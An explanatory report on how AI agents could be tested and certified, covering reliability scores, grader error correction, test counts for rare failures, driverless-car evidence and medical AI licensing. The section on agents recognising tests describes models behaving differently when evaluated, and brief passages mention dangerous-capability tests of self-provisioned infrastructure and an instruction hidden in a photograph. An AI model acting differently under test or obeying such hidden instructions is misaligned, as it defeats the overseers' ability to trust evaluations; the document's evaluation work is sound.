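They concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, lists the scores for all 15 agents. Averaging them in two groups shows where the improvement came from:

| | Six most accurate agents | Other nine agents |
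|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Reliability rose with accuracy across the 15 agents, with a correlation of about 0.92, although the overall reliability score only went from 0.69 for the worst agent to 0.87 for the best. Most of the rise came from predictability, which is scored with the Brier score and so partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.83 if it succeeds in 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it succeeds in 20%, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Consistency is a fairer test of the researchers' conclusion, and it hardly improved. The least accurate agent, which succeeded in 17% of tasks, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time.

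Agents coped well with broken tools, but some were surprisingly sensitive to wording. Calibration, the ability to estimate their overall success rate, had improved in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which of their answers were wrong, had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A refund agent that hands cases to staff when it is unsure depends on discrimination. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

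The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The most reliable agent had a safety score of 0.99, yet it broke a rule in about 2% of tasks. At 30,000 requests a month, that would be about 600 violations. A certifier therefore can't use the safety score to check whether serious failures stay within a 0.01% limit.

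In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that reliability won't matter once accuracy is high enough. They agree in principle, but think that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. They admit that their choice of measures is partly subjective. Their first version of outcome consistency scored every task without a unanimous result as zero, until outside readers noticed the mistake. Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are also a narrow basis for conclusions about all agents.

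Traditional reliability engineering starts from the probability of failure under a known operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this definition because a general-purpose agent has no fixed profile and no agreed definition of failure. The refund certificate specifies both the profile and what counts as a failure, so its certifier can keep the failure rate as the main result and use the other measures to find out why the agent fails and whether it detects its own failures.

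### Pass, fail or inconclusive

An exam for people has to end in a decision. A clerk who scores 64 passes and one who scores 63 fails, even though a retake might reverse their results. Agents are cheaper to retest, so a certifier can call a result inconclusive and keep testing.

Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a rule for scoring repeated runs in *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change. The tester sets a required success rate, runs a test scenario repeatedly and calculates a confidence interval for the true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

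In Bhardwaj's example, the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. That is 90%, but the verdict is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 83% and 95%, so the verdict is still inconclusive. With 180 in 200, its lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes. By the same rule, four wrong decisions in 1,000 requests would be inconclusive against the refund certificate's limit of 0.5%.

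This verdict is useful only if it stops the certifier from issuing the certificate, even though the supplier will argue that 90% is more than 85%. The certifier also mustn't keep adding trials until the agent passes, because each extra check of the results is another chance to pass by luck. It can fix the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, such as the one in *AgentAssay*. Sequential tests set stricter boundaries so that the certifier can check the results after every trial.

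The 50 trials all repeat a single scenario. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a set of scenarios fails if any scenario fails, and passes only if they all pass. With many scenarios, a good agent may fail one by bad luck, so Bhardwaj also requires stronger evidence for each fail.

### Automated graders and their mistakes

To score the results, certifiers must determine which runs succeeded. If a person needs three minutes to read a conversation, reading 20,000 takes 1,000 hours. Certifiers therefore use automated graders, which are programs that check whether the agent passed each test.

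The simplest graders compare the final state of the database with the correct one. If the payment record should show one refund of $80 but shows two, the agent has failed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes these graders as fast, cheap and objective, but their scores are only as accurate as the answer key. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents' measured accuracy was considerably lower when the faulty tasks were included.

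The software that runs the tests can also distort the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the test software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The certifier has to decide beforehand how to count such runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts every system error as a failed attempt. That is reasonable for the refund agent if the same error would leave a real customer without an answer, but not if only the test software was at fault.

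A payment record doesn't show whether the agent revealed somebody's address or demanded unnecessary evidence. For this, certifiers usually have another language model read the conversation. Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake, and when failures are rare, even a good grader can give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, and the grader catches 95% of failures and clears 98% of successes. In 20,000 conversations, the result would be:

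| | Flagged as failures | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real successes | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Successes far outnumber failures, so about four in five of the grader's flags (398 of 493) are successes wrongly marked as failures. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.5%, five times the true rate. A certifier that relied on this figure would reject an agent that exactly meets the limit.

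If the certifier knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If an automated grader flags 2.465% of conversations, catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of the conversations without one, the true failure rate is (2.465% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) = 0.5%. To estimate the grader's error rates, the certifier needs a sample of conversations that people have also graded. The sample has to come from the same agent and the same kinds of request, because a grader may be good at spotting wrong amounts and bad at spotting leaked addresses.

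The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1.8% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.7%, and the agent would be over the limit. Even 1,000 human-graded successes would only measure the false alarm rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the agent is within the limit. The catch rate is also hard to measure, since a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about five failures. The certifier can add conversations with known mistakes, but invented mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones.

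For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read every conversation the grader flags. At three minutes each, the 493 flagged conversations take about 25 hours to read, and the readers would find the 95 real failures among them. They must also read a random sample of the conversations the grader cleared. If they read 1,000 and find no failures, then at 95% confidence there could still be as many as 58 failures among all 19,507 cleared conversations. Adding the 95 known failures gives a failure rate of almost 0.8%, so the certifier would have to read more of the cleared conversations before supporting a limit of 0.5%.

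### A grader and an examining committee

A Polish experiment shows how far a grader can be from human experts. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts in Poland, and its candidates must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) describe how three language models took the 2025 exam and the official committee marked their judgments. The researchers then gave the same texts to GPT-4o, together with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100:

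| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but the grader passed them with high marks and barely distinguished the best from the worst. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and the grader gave every one 28. On style and language, the marks for the two better judgments were almost the same. The judgments read well, and even the committee was impressed until it noticed that they cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions.

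The experiment shows that a grader can be incompetent even when it has marking criteria and a correct answer. It tested only one outdated grader on three texts, so it can't establish how often current graders are wrong, and marking a legal judgment is much harder than deciding whether a shop should refund a pair of boots. The correction formula couldn't have corrected this grader's scores either, because when a grader passes everything, its catch rate and false alarm rate are both zero and the formula divides by zero.

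### When an agent recognises a test

Developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have found that their models can sometimes tell a test from real use. The test set-up can make this easy. For example, Rabanser and colleagues checked their own software and found that the file paths they gave to agents contained the name of the benchmark.

People also behave better when an examiner is watching, which is one reason for long periods of supervised work. Certifying an agent depends on inferring its failure rate in use from its failure rate in tests. A confidence bound allows for chance in drawing the test cases, but it relies on the agent treating a test request like the same request from a customer. If the agent acts differently when it recognises a test, the two rates may differ by an amount that the tests can't reveal. Another 10,000 simulated conversations would narrow the confidence interval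 without reducing this uncertainty.

An agent is less likely to recognise a more realistic test, but a certifier can't prove that it hasn't. If the agent makes clearly more mistakes in a pilot with real customers than in the tests, it may have recognised the tests, or the simulation may have been unrealistic.

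## Working out how many tests a claim needs

The refund certificate allows minor failures in up to 3% of requests, wrong decisions in up to 0.5% and serious failures in up to 0.01%. A certifier can calculate how many test conversations it takes to check each limit, provided the test requests resemble real ones, the grader makes no mistakes and the agent treats testers as it treats customers.

### Counting tests and failures

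An agent that fails each request independently with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting n requests right in a row. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Passing 100 tests without a failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. With 299 tests, the chance drops to just below 5%.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

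(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p, or p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

If some tests fail, the certifier can use a method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The bound is now the failure rate at which the agent would have had a 5% chance of failing as few tests as it did, or fewer. For one failure, the equation is:

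(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

These are the numbers of tests that support each limit at 95% confidence:

| Limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| One in a million | 3.00 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

If each simulated conversation costs 20 cents and none fails, testing costs $60 for the first limit, about $6,000 for the refund agent's limit on serious failures, and $600,000 for a limit of one failure in a million.

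For k failures in n tests, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can calculate. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this bound to certify control software, such as software that runs parts of a mobile phone network, when vendors don't reveal how it works. They reject the simpler formula based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable for very low failure rates. If no test has failed, that formula gives an upper bound of zero, even after a single test.

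### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that an agent over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that has passed has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that also depends on which agents apply.

Suppose 100 agents apply for a certificate that limits the failure rate to 0.1%, and each has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure. Twenty of them have a true failure rate of 0.01%, and the other 80 are just over the limit. About 15 of the good agents and four of the others will pass, so about one in five certified agents will be over the limit. If only five of the 100 were good, more than half of the certified agents would be over it.

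In the example, a quarter of the good agents are also refused certification, although they fail only a tenth as often as the limit allows. The certifier could instead run 6,294 tests and allow up to two failures. An agent just over the limit would still have a 5% chance of passing, but a good agent's chance would rise from 74% to 97%. The extra tests mostly protect good agents from bad luck, so suppliers have a reason to pay for them.

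The 95% confidence level has no special status. *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 7,000 tests without a failure at 50% confidence, 30,000 at 95% and 46,000 at 99%.

### Tests that resemble each other

The formulas require independent tests, so GS and colleagues start every test from a fresh random state. But test writers often save work by turning one scenario into many variants. They might write 500 refund scenarios, then change the name, product and wording to get ten versions of each. The resulting 5,000 tests are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail several of its variants.

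Correlation measures how much the results within a scenario go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all variants pass or all fail). When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one variant fails, any other variant of the same scenario has about a 50% chance of failing too. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, use this formula:

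equivalent independent tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (variants per scenario − 1) × correlation)

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 5,000 tests are equivalent to about 909 independent ones. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.33%, whereas 5,000 independent tests would have given 0.06%.

More variants of each scenario would add little information. A thousand variants of each would make half a million tests but give only as much information as 999 independent ones. If an agent fails half the variants of a scenario it misunderstands, five variants have a 97% chance of revealing the problem, and further variants mostly confirm it. The certifier learns far more from 5,000 different scenarios with one version each.

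The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rule of thumb when no test fails. A result with no failures also gives no information about how failures are correlated, so the certifier has to take the correlation from an earlier version's failures or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case, the 5,000 tests count as 500 independent tests, and the bound is 0.6%.

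### Separate claims for groups of users

If older customers send 5% of the requests and the agent fails only with them, an overall failure rate of 0.1% means that it fails on 2% of their requests. A shop may therefore want the 0.1% limit to hold for each of ten groups.

Each group then needs its own 2,995 tests without a failure, or almost 30,000 in total. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.01% in every group has only a 5% chance of passing them all. If the certifier runs 6,294 tests per group and allows two failures in each, the chance of passing in all ten groups rises to 77%, but the total rises to about 63,000 tests, 21 times the 2,995 needed for a single failure-free result.

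If the certifier issues the certificate only when all ten groups pass, it can test each group at 95% confidence, because an agent that is over the limit in any group has at most a 5% chance of passing there. The same applies to the three limits in the refund certificate. If the certificate instead lists whichever groups passed, the certifier also needs a stricter confidence level. At 95%, an agent over the limit in every group would have a 40% chance of getting at least one group onto the list. Testing each group at 99.5% confidence keeps the risk of any wrong entry below 5%, and takes 5,296 clean tests per group.

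### Stopping early

Adding tests after a failure makes an agent more likely to pass. If the limit is a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent at that limit has a 5% chance of passing a plan fixed in advance, whether the plan is 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. If the certifier starts with 2,995 tests, continues to 4,742 after one failure and then to 6,294 after a second, the agent has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to 9.4%.

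Sequential tests avoid this problem. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule that compares two failure rates, one clearly good and one unacceptable. For wrong decisions by the refund agent, these might be 0.1% and 0.5%. The certifier keeps a score that starts at zero:

- A failure adds ln(0.5% ÷ 0.1%) = 1.61, because failures are five times as likely from the bad agent.
- A success subtracts ln(99.9% ÷ 99.5%) = 0.004, because successes are only slightly more likely from the good one.
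- At −2.94 the agent passes, and at +2.94 it fails. These boundaries are ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) and its opposite, and they keep the risk of either mistake at about 5%.

An agent with no failures passes after 734 tests, and each failure adds about 400 more. Two failures within the first 70 or so tests are enough to reject an agent. On average, the certifier needs roughly 1,100 tests to pass the good agent and 650 to reject the bad one. A fixed-length plan with the same error risks takes about 1,830 tests and allows four failures. A sequential plan sometimes runs longer than that, so certifiers should set a maximum number of tests and treat the result as inconclusive if they reach it without a decision.

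### Telling close rates apart

Many more tests are necessary when an agent is only slightly better than the limit. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the number of tests that will show, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of success, that a failure rate r is below a limit L:

n = r × (2.49 ÷ (L − r))²

The formula squares the gap between the rates because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the error requires four times as many tests. By this formula, an agent that makes wrong decisions in 0.4% of requests needs about 25,000 tests to show that it meets the 0.5% limit, and an agent at 0.45% needs about 111,000. An exact calculation gives somewhat higher numbers than this approximate formula.

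A supplier who wants to prove that an update has lowered the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.45% needs even more tests, because the old rate is also an estimate. For most shops, such a small improvement isn't worth proving. The certifier can avoid the expense by telling suppliers in advance that agents close to the limit will probably get an inconclusive result.

### Evidence for tasks with several steps

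Some harms happen only if an agent, or somebody attacking it, succeeds at several steps. For example, evaluators of dangerous abilities ask whether an agent could set up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes are too rare to count, so evaluators divide the task into milestones. They prepare a computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier milestones, start the agent there, and see whether it passes the next one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* works out what such tests can certify if the agent fails all of them, which is the desired result.

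In the paper's model, the agent has to pass k milestones in order and has a budget of B attempts, each at one milestone. A failed attempt sends it back to the last checkpoint. If there are no checkpoints, it returns to the beginning and needs k successes in a row. This winning run can end at B − k + 1 different points. If the agent never loses progress, any k successes among the B attempts are enough, and there are C(B, k) ways to choose them. With a chance p of passing each milestone, this gives two upper limits on the probability of completing the task:

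no progress kept: (B − k + 1) × p^k

all progress kept: C(B, k) × p^k

For four milestones, 100 attempts and a 1% chance of success at each attempt, the upper limit on the agent's chance of passing all four is about one in a million without checkpoints and 3.9% if it keeps all its progress. The same test results can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

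The main result is a formula for the number of failed test runs that can certify a very small completion probability ε:

tests ≈ ln(1 ÷ α) × (B^a ÷ (a! × ε))^(1 ÷ K)

Here α is the permitted risk of a wrong certificate, a is the number of stretches between checkpoints that the agent is still unlikely to complete within its budget, and K is the number of milestones in those stretches. The paper proves that when ε is very small, no valid plan can use noticeably fewer tests, and that the best plans divide the tests equally among these K milestones. For a task with four milestones, allowing the agent ten times as many attempts multiplies the number of tests needed by 1.8 without checkpoints, by 3.2 with one checkpoint halfway, and by ten if the agent keeps all its progress. To certify a completion probability of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200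 tests without checkpoints but 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress.

The paper applies this to a published evaluation from 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones. Both failed all ten runs at every milestone. By the zero-failure formula, 40 failed runs at 97.5% confidence are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone, because 0.912^40 is about 0.025. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. If the agent loses all progress when it fails, the evaluation supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the same runs support that claim for only ten attempts.

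The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success is never higher in use than in the tests, whatever has happened before, and that the agent can't take a shortcut past a milestone. A shared cause can make the calculation wrong. In the paper's example, in 1% of campaigns every attempt succeeds, and in the rest every attempt fails. Tests would show a 1% chance of passing each milestone, which suggests a 0.01% chance of passing two in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%.

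A fraudster attacking the refund agent might need to get a forged photograph accepted, avoid a supervisor and then change the account that receives the money. If every chat starts afresh, a fraudster who fails at any step loses all progress, but if the agent saves "photograph approved" in the customer's file, the fraudster can return the next day and continue from there. A certifier should therefore find out what the agent saves between chats before deciding how many attacks to test.

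### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Testing the refund agent to a limit of 0.01% is affordable, but some failures need far lower limits. If a supplier's agents handle a million tasks a day and society will tolerate one catastrophe in ten years, the failure rate has to be below one in 3.65 billion. Showing this takes about 11 billion tests without a failure, which at 20 cents each would cost $2.2 billion.

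Engineers have already met this problem in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

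Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real life. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. The exception often applies to AI agents, because a certifier can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. But they warned that checking whether an answer is right can take much longer than producing it.

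Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working after a period without failures. For an observer with no prior knowledge:

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the system will survive the next 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first watch it work for a billion hours. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed 3,000 tests has an even chance of passing 3,000 more.

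A supplier's good reputation adds less than one might expect. If all five of its previous products were reliable enough, a similar calculation gives a probability of (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 86%, that the sixth will be too. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with probabilistic testing.

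Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt was whether the test software and the program that judges the results could be trusted. If there is a 5% chance that the simulated payment system hides double payments, then even after a million clean results, nobody can be more than 95% sure that the tests would have revealed them. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, from their earlier paper, because how much testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

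Kalra and Paddock made the argument famous with self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three kinds of claim at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if none occurs in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
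| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

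Some safety engineers thought this too pessimistic. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He read the RAND graph as showing that a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to drive in the same conditions as human drivers, equally often. Bishop's figure also applies only if the cars have no crashes, but Google's test cars had been in 11, most of them minor, in 1.3 million miles.

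Counting a more frequent kind of failure works if it has a stable connection to the serious kind. That connection is doubtful for the refund agent, which may rarely misread the returns policy but still obey an instruction a fraudster has hidden in a photograph.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula assumes no prior knowledge of the agent. In practice, a certifier may have inspected the payment software, tested the previous version and read the supplier's own results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock, arguing that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

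Bayesian statistics can combine such prior confidence with test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) also point out that evidence usually cannot remove all doubt about a claimed failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods need only a few statements of belief and assume the least favourable distribution that fits them.

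For example, a certifier might be 90% confident before testing that the refund agent's rate of serious failures is at most 0.001%. The claim only requires 0.01%. In the least favourable case, the good 90% lies exactly at 0.001% and the other 10% just above 0.01%. After n clean tests, the probability that the agent meets the claim is at least:

0.9 × 0.99999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999^n + 0.1 × 0.9999^n)

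This reaches 95% probability after about 8,300 tests, compared with almost 30,000 without prior evidence. But if only 50% confidence was justified at the start, the same 8,300 tests raise the probability to 68%, and reaching 95% takes about 32,700. The reduction in tests comes entirely from the certifier's prior confidence, which the supplier will want to be high. The mailing-list message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

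Testing components separately can reduce the number of tests even further. Suppose a refund above $200 goes out without approval only if the agent requests it wrongly and the payment block also fails. For each of these two failures, the certifier can show with 97.5% confidence that it happens in at most 0.1% of cases by running 3,688 tests without a failure. If the two failures are independent, their combined rate is at most one in a million. Showing this takes about 7,400 tests instead of three million.

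Independence is a large assumption. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes from earlier work that, unless something rules out such a connection, tests of the components can't support a stronger claim than tests of the whole. A block of a few lines of ordinary code fails for different reasons from a language model, so independence between the two is fairly plausible. It is much less plausible when a second language model checks the first one's decisions, especially if both come from the same developer.

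### What driverless fleets have added

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death. Waymo's figure counts all miles, including those with any fatal crashes, so it doesn't by itself show that the fleet met their condition. At the human fatality rate, that distance would have produced about three deaths, which is too few for a precise comparison.

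Waymo's record on more frequent events is strong. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks in five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are its own results, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. That study covered about 50 million earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

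Although Waymo's average crash rate was lower than that of human drivers, its rate in Austin was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand, so the record doesn't show how they would do elsewhere.

Kalra and Paddock were writing about proof before release, but most of this evidence came from carrying passengers. At Waymo's pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers 275 million miles in less than 16 months. The 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement in the death rate would still take more than 50 years, although a much larger improvement would need fewer miles.

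A system's long record of reliability can also end abruptly when every copy has the same fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

An agent that handles a million refund requests a day gathers experience much faster than any taxi fleet. In three days it receives the three million requests that could support an error-rate limit of one in a million. But a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while a customer wrongly refused $40 may give up without complaining. The supplier can't count those three million decisions as successes until someone has checked them.

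## Licensing medical AI through exams and supervised practice

New American doctors take licensing exams and spend years in residency, where they treat real patients while senior doctors review their work. Several researchers want medical AI to go through similar stages, and Utah already lets AI systems renew prescriptions under supervision. These are the closest attempts so far to certify AI agents the way people are certified.

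### Two proposals for a licence

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argued for licensing AI systems that do a broad range of clinical work, because existing device rules suit narrower tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency for medicines and medical devices, had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A regulator can test scan-reading software on the kind of scan it reads, but a language model may interpret blood tests, suggest doses and advise patients, which is closer to a doctor's range of work. Bressman and colleagues thought, however, that letting AI practise independently might still be too big a step.

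Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing procedure for clinical AI in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI first takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at or above the median of recent human candidates. It then works in the clinic under supervision until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients. After that, it gets a limited licence for that clinic, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring in between. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, would run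 the system.

Requiring a model to reach the median human score is stricter than the requirement for people, since about half of human candidates score below the median and many of them become doctors. It would still stop few current models, because models have done well on such questions for years. A high score is also weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. Most of the protection would come from the supervised period and the limited scope.

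Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing the exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants developers to measure the faults typical of language models before any patient is at risk. These include inventing facts, telling users what they want to hear, and giving different answers to the same case. Bergman and his co-authors would keep the exam as the entrance requirement and rely on supervision to reveal such faults. The federal office they propose could narrow this disagreement, because it would also set competency benchmarks with the bodies that oversee residencies, hospitals and specialties. Bressman's approach is difficult in practice because somebody still has to write and agree on the new tests, whereas the human exams already exist.

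Both proposals would limit what the AI may do, and Bergman's would sensibly tie the licence to one clinic. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with another hospital's patients.

### A model bill with licence classes

The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill for states. The bill would license the company that runs an AI service, so patients could sue the company and the state could discipline it. The company would need insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover.

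The bill has three classes of licence. Class A is for services that a state regulates as medical practice and that don't rely on FDA clearance, and Class B is for software that the FDA has cleared. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. Each licence also carries a level of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, for companies that want one anyway, for example to get paid by insurers |
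| L1 | Advise on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Diagnose or treat under a licensed person who can intervene |
| L3 | Diagnose, treat or prescribe without a person supervising each case |

A service that renewed prescriptions on its own without FDA clearance would need Class A at L3. Newcomers would normally start with a two-year provisional licence. During that time, the state could limit the number of patients, the region or the conditions treated, and require doctors to review a certain number of cases. The company would get a full licence if its AI at least matched human benchmarks and met the other agreed safety benchmarks.

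The bill puts much of the burden of proof on the regulator. To restrict what licensed AI may do through a general rule, the state would need six of nine votes on an advisory board, substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and a finding that no milder rule would work. It would also have to decide on each complete application within 90 days, or 120 if an ethics review is needed. If it missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days.

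The Cicero Institute argues that waiting lists and doctor shortages already harm patients, and that established professions may use safety rules to protect their income. Both concerns are reasonable, but a missed deadline is not evidence that an AI is safe, and rare harms usually become apparent only after many patients have used a service.

Companies would have to keep a copy of every version of their AI's decision logic for two years so that state investigators could replay what happened to a patient. This duty wouldn't cover components the company can't access, such as another developer's language model, which in many agents makes most of the decisions.

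### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in practice. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company during a trial. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Doctronic's system went live in January 2026. It may renew a licensed provider's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

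In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite being titled a draft, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, with one possible extension. Legally, this is neither a licence nor a certificate, and the agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

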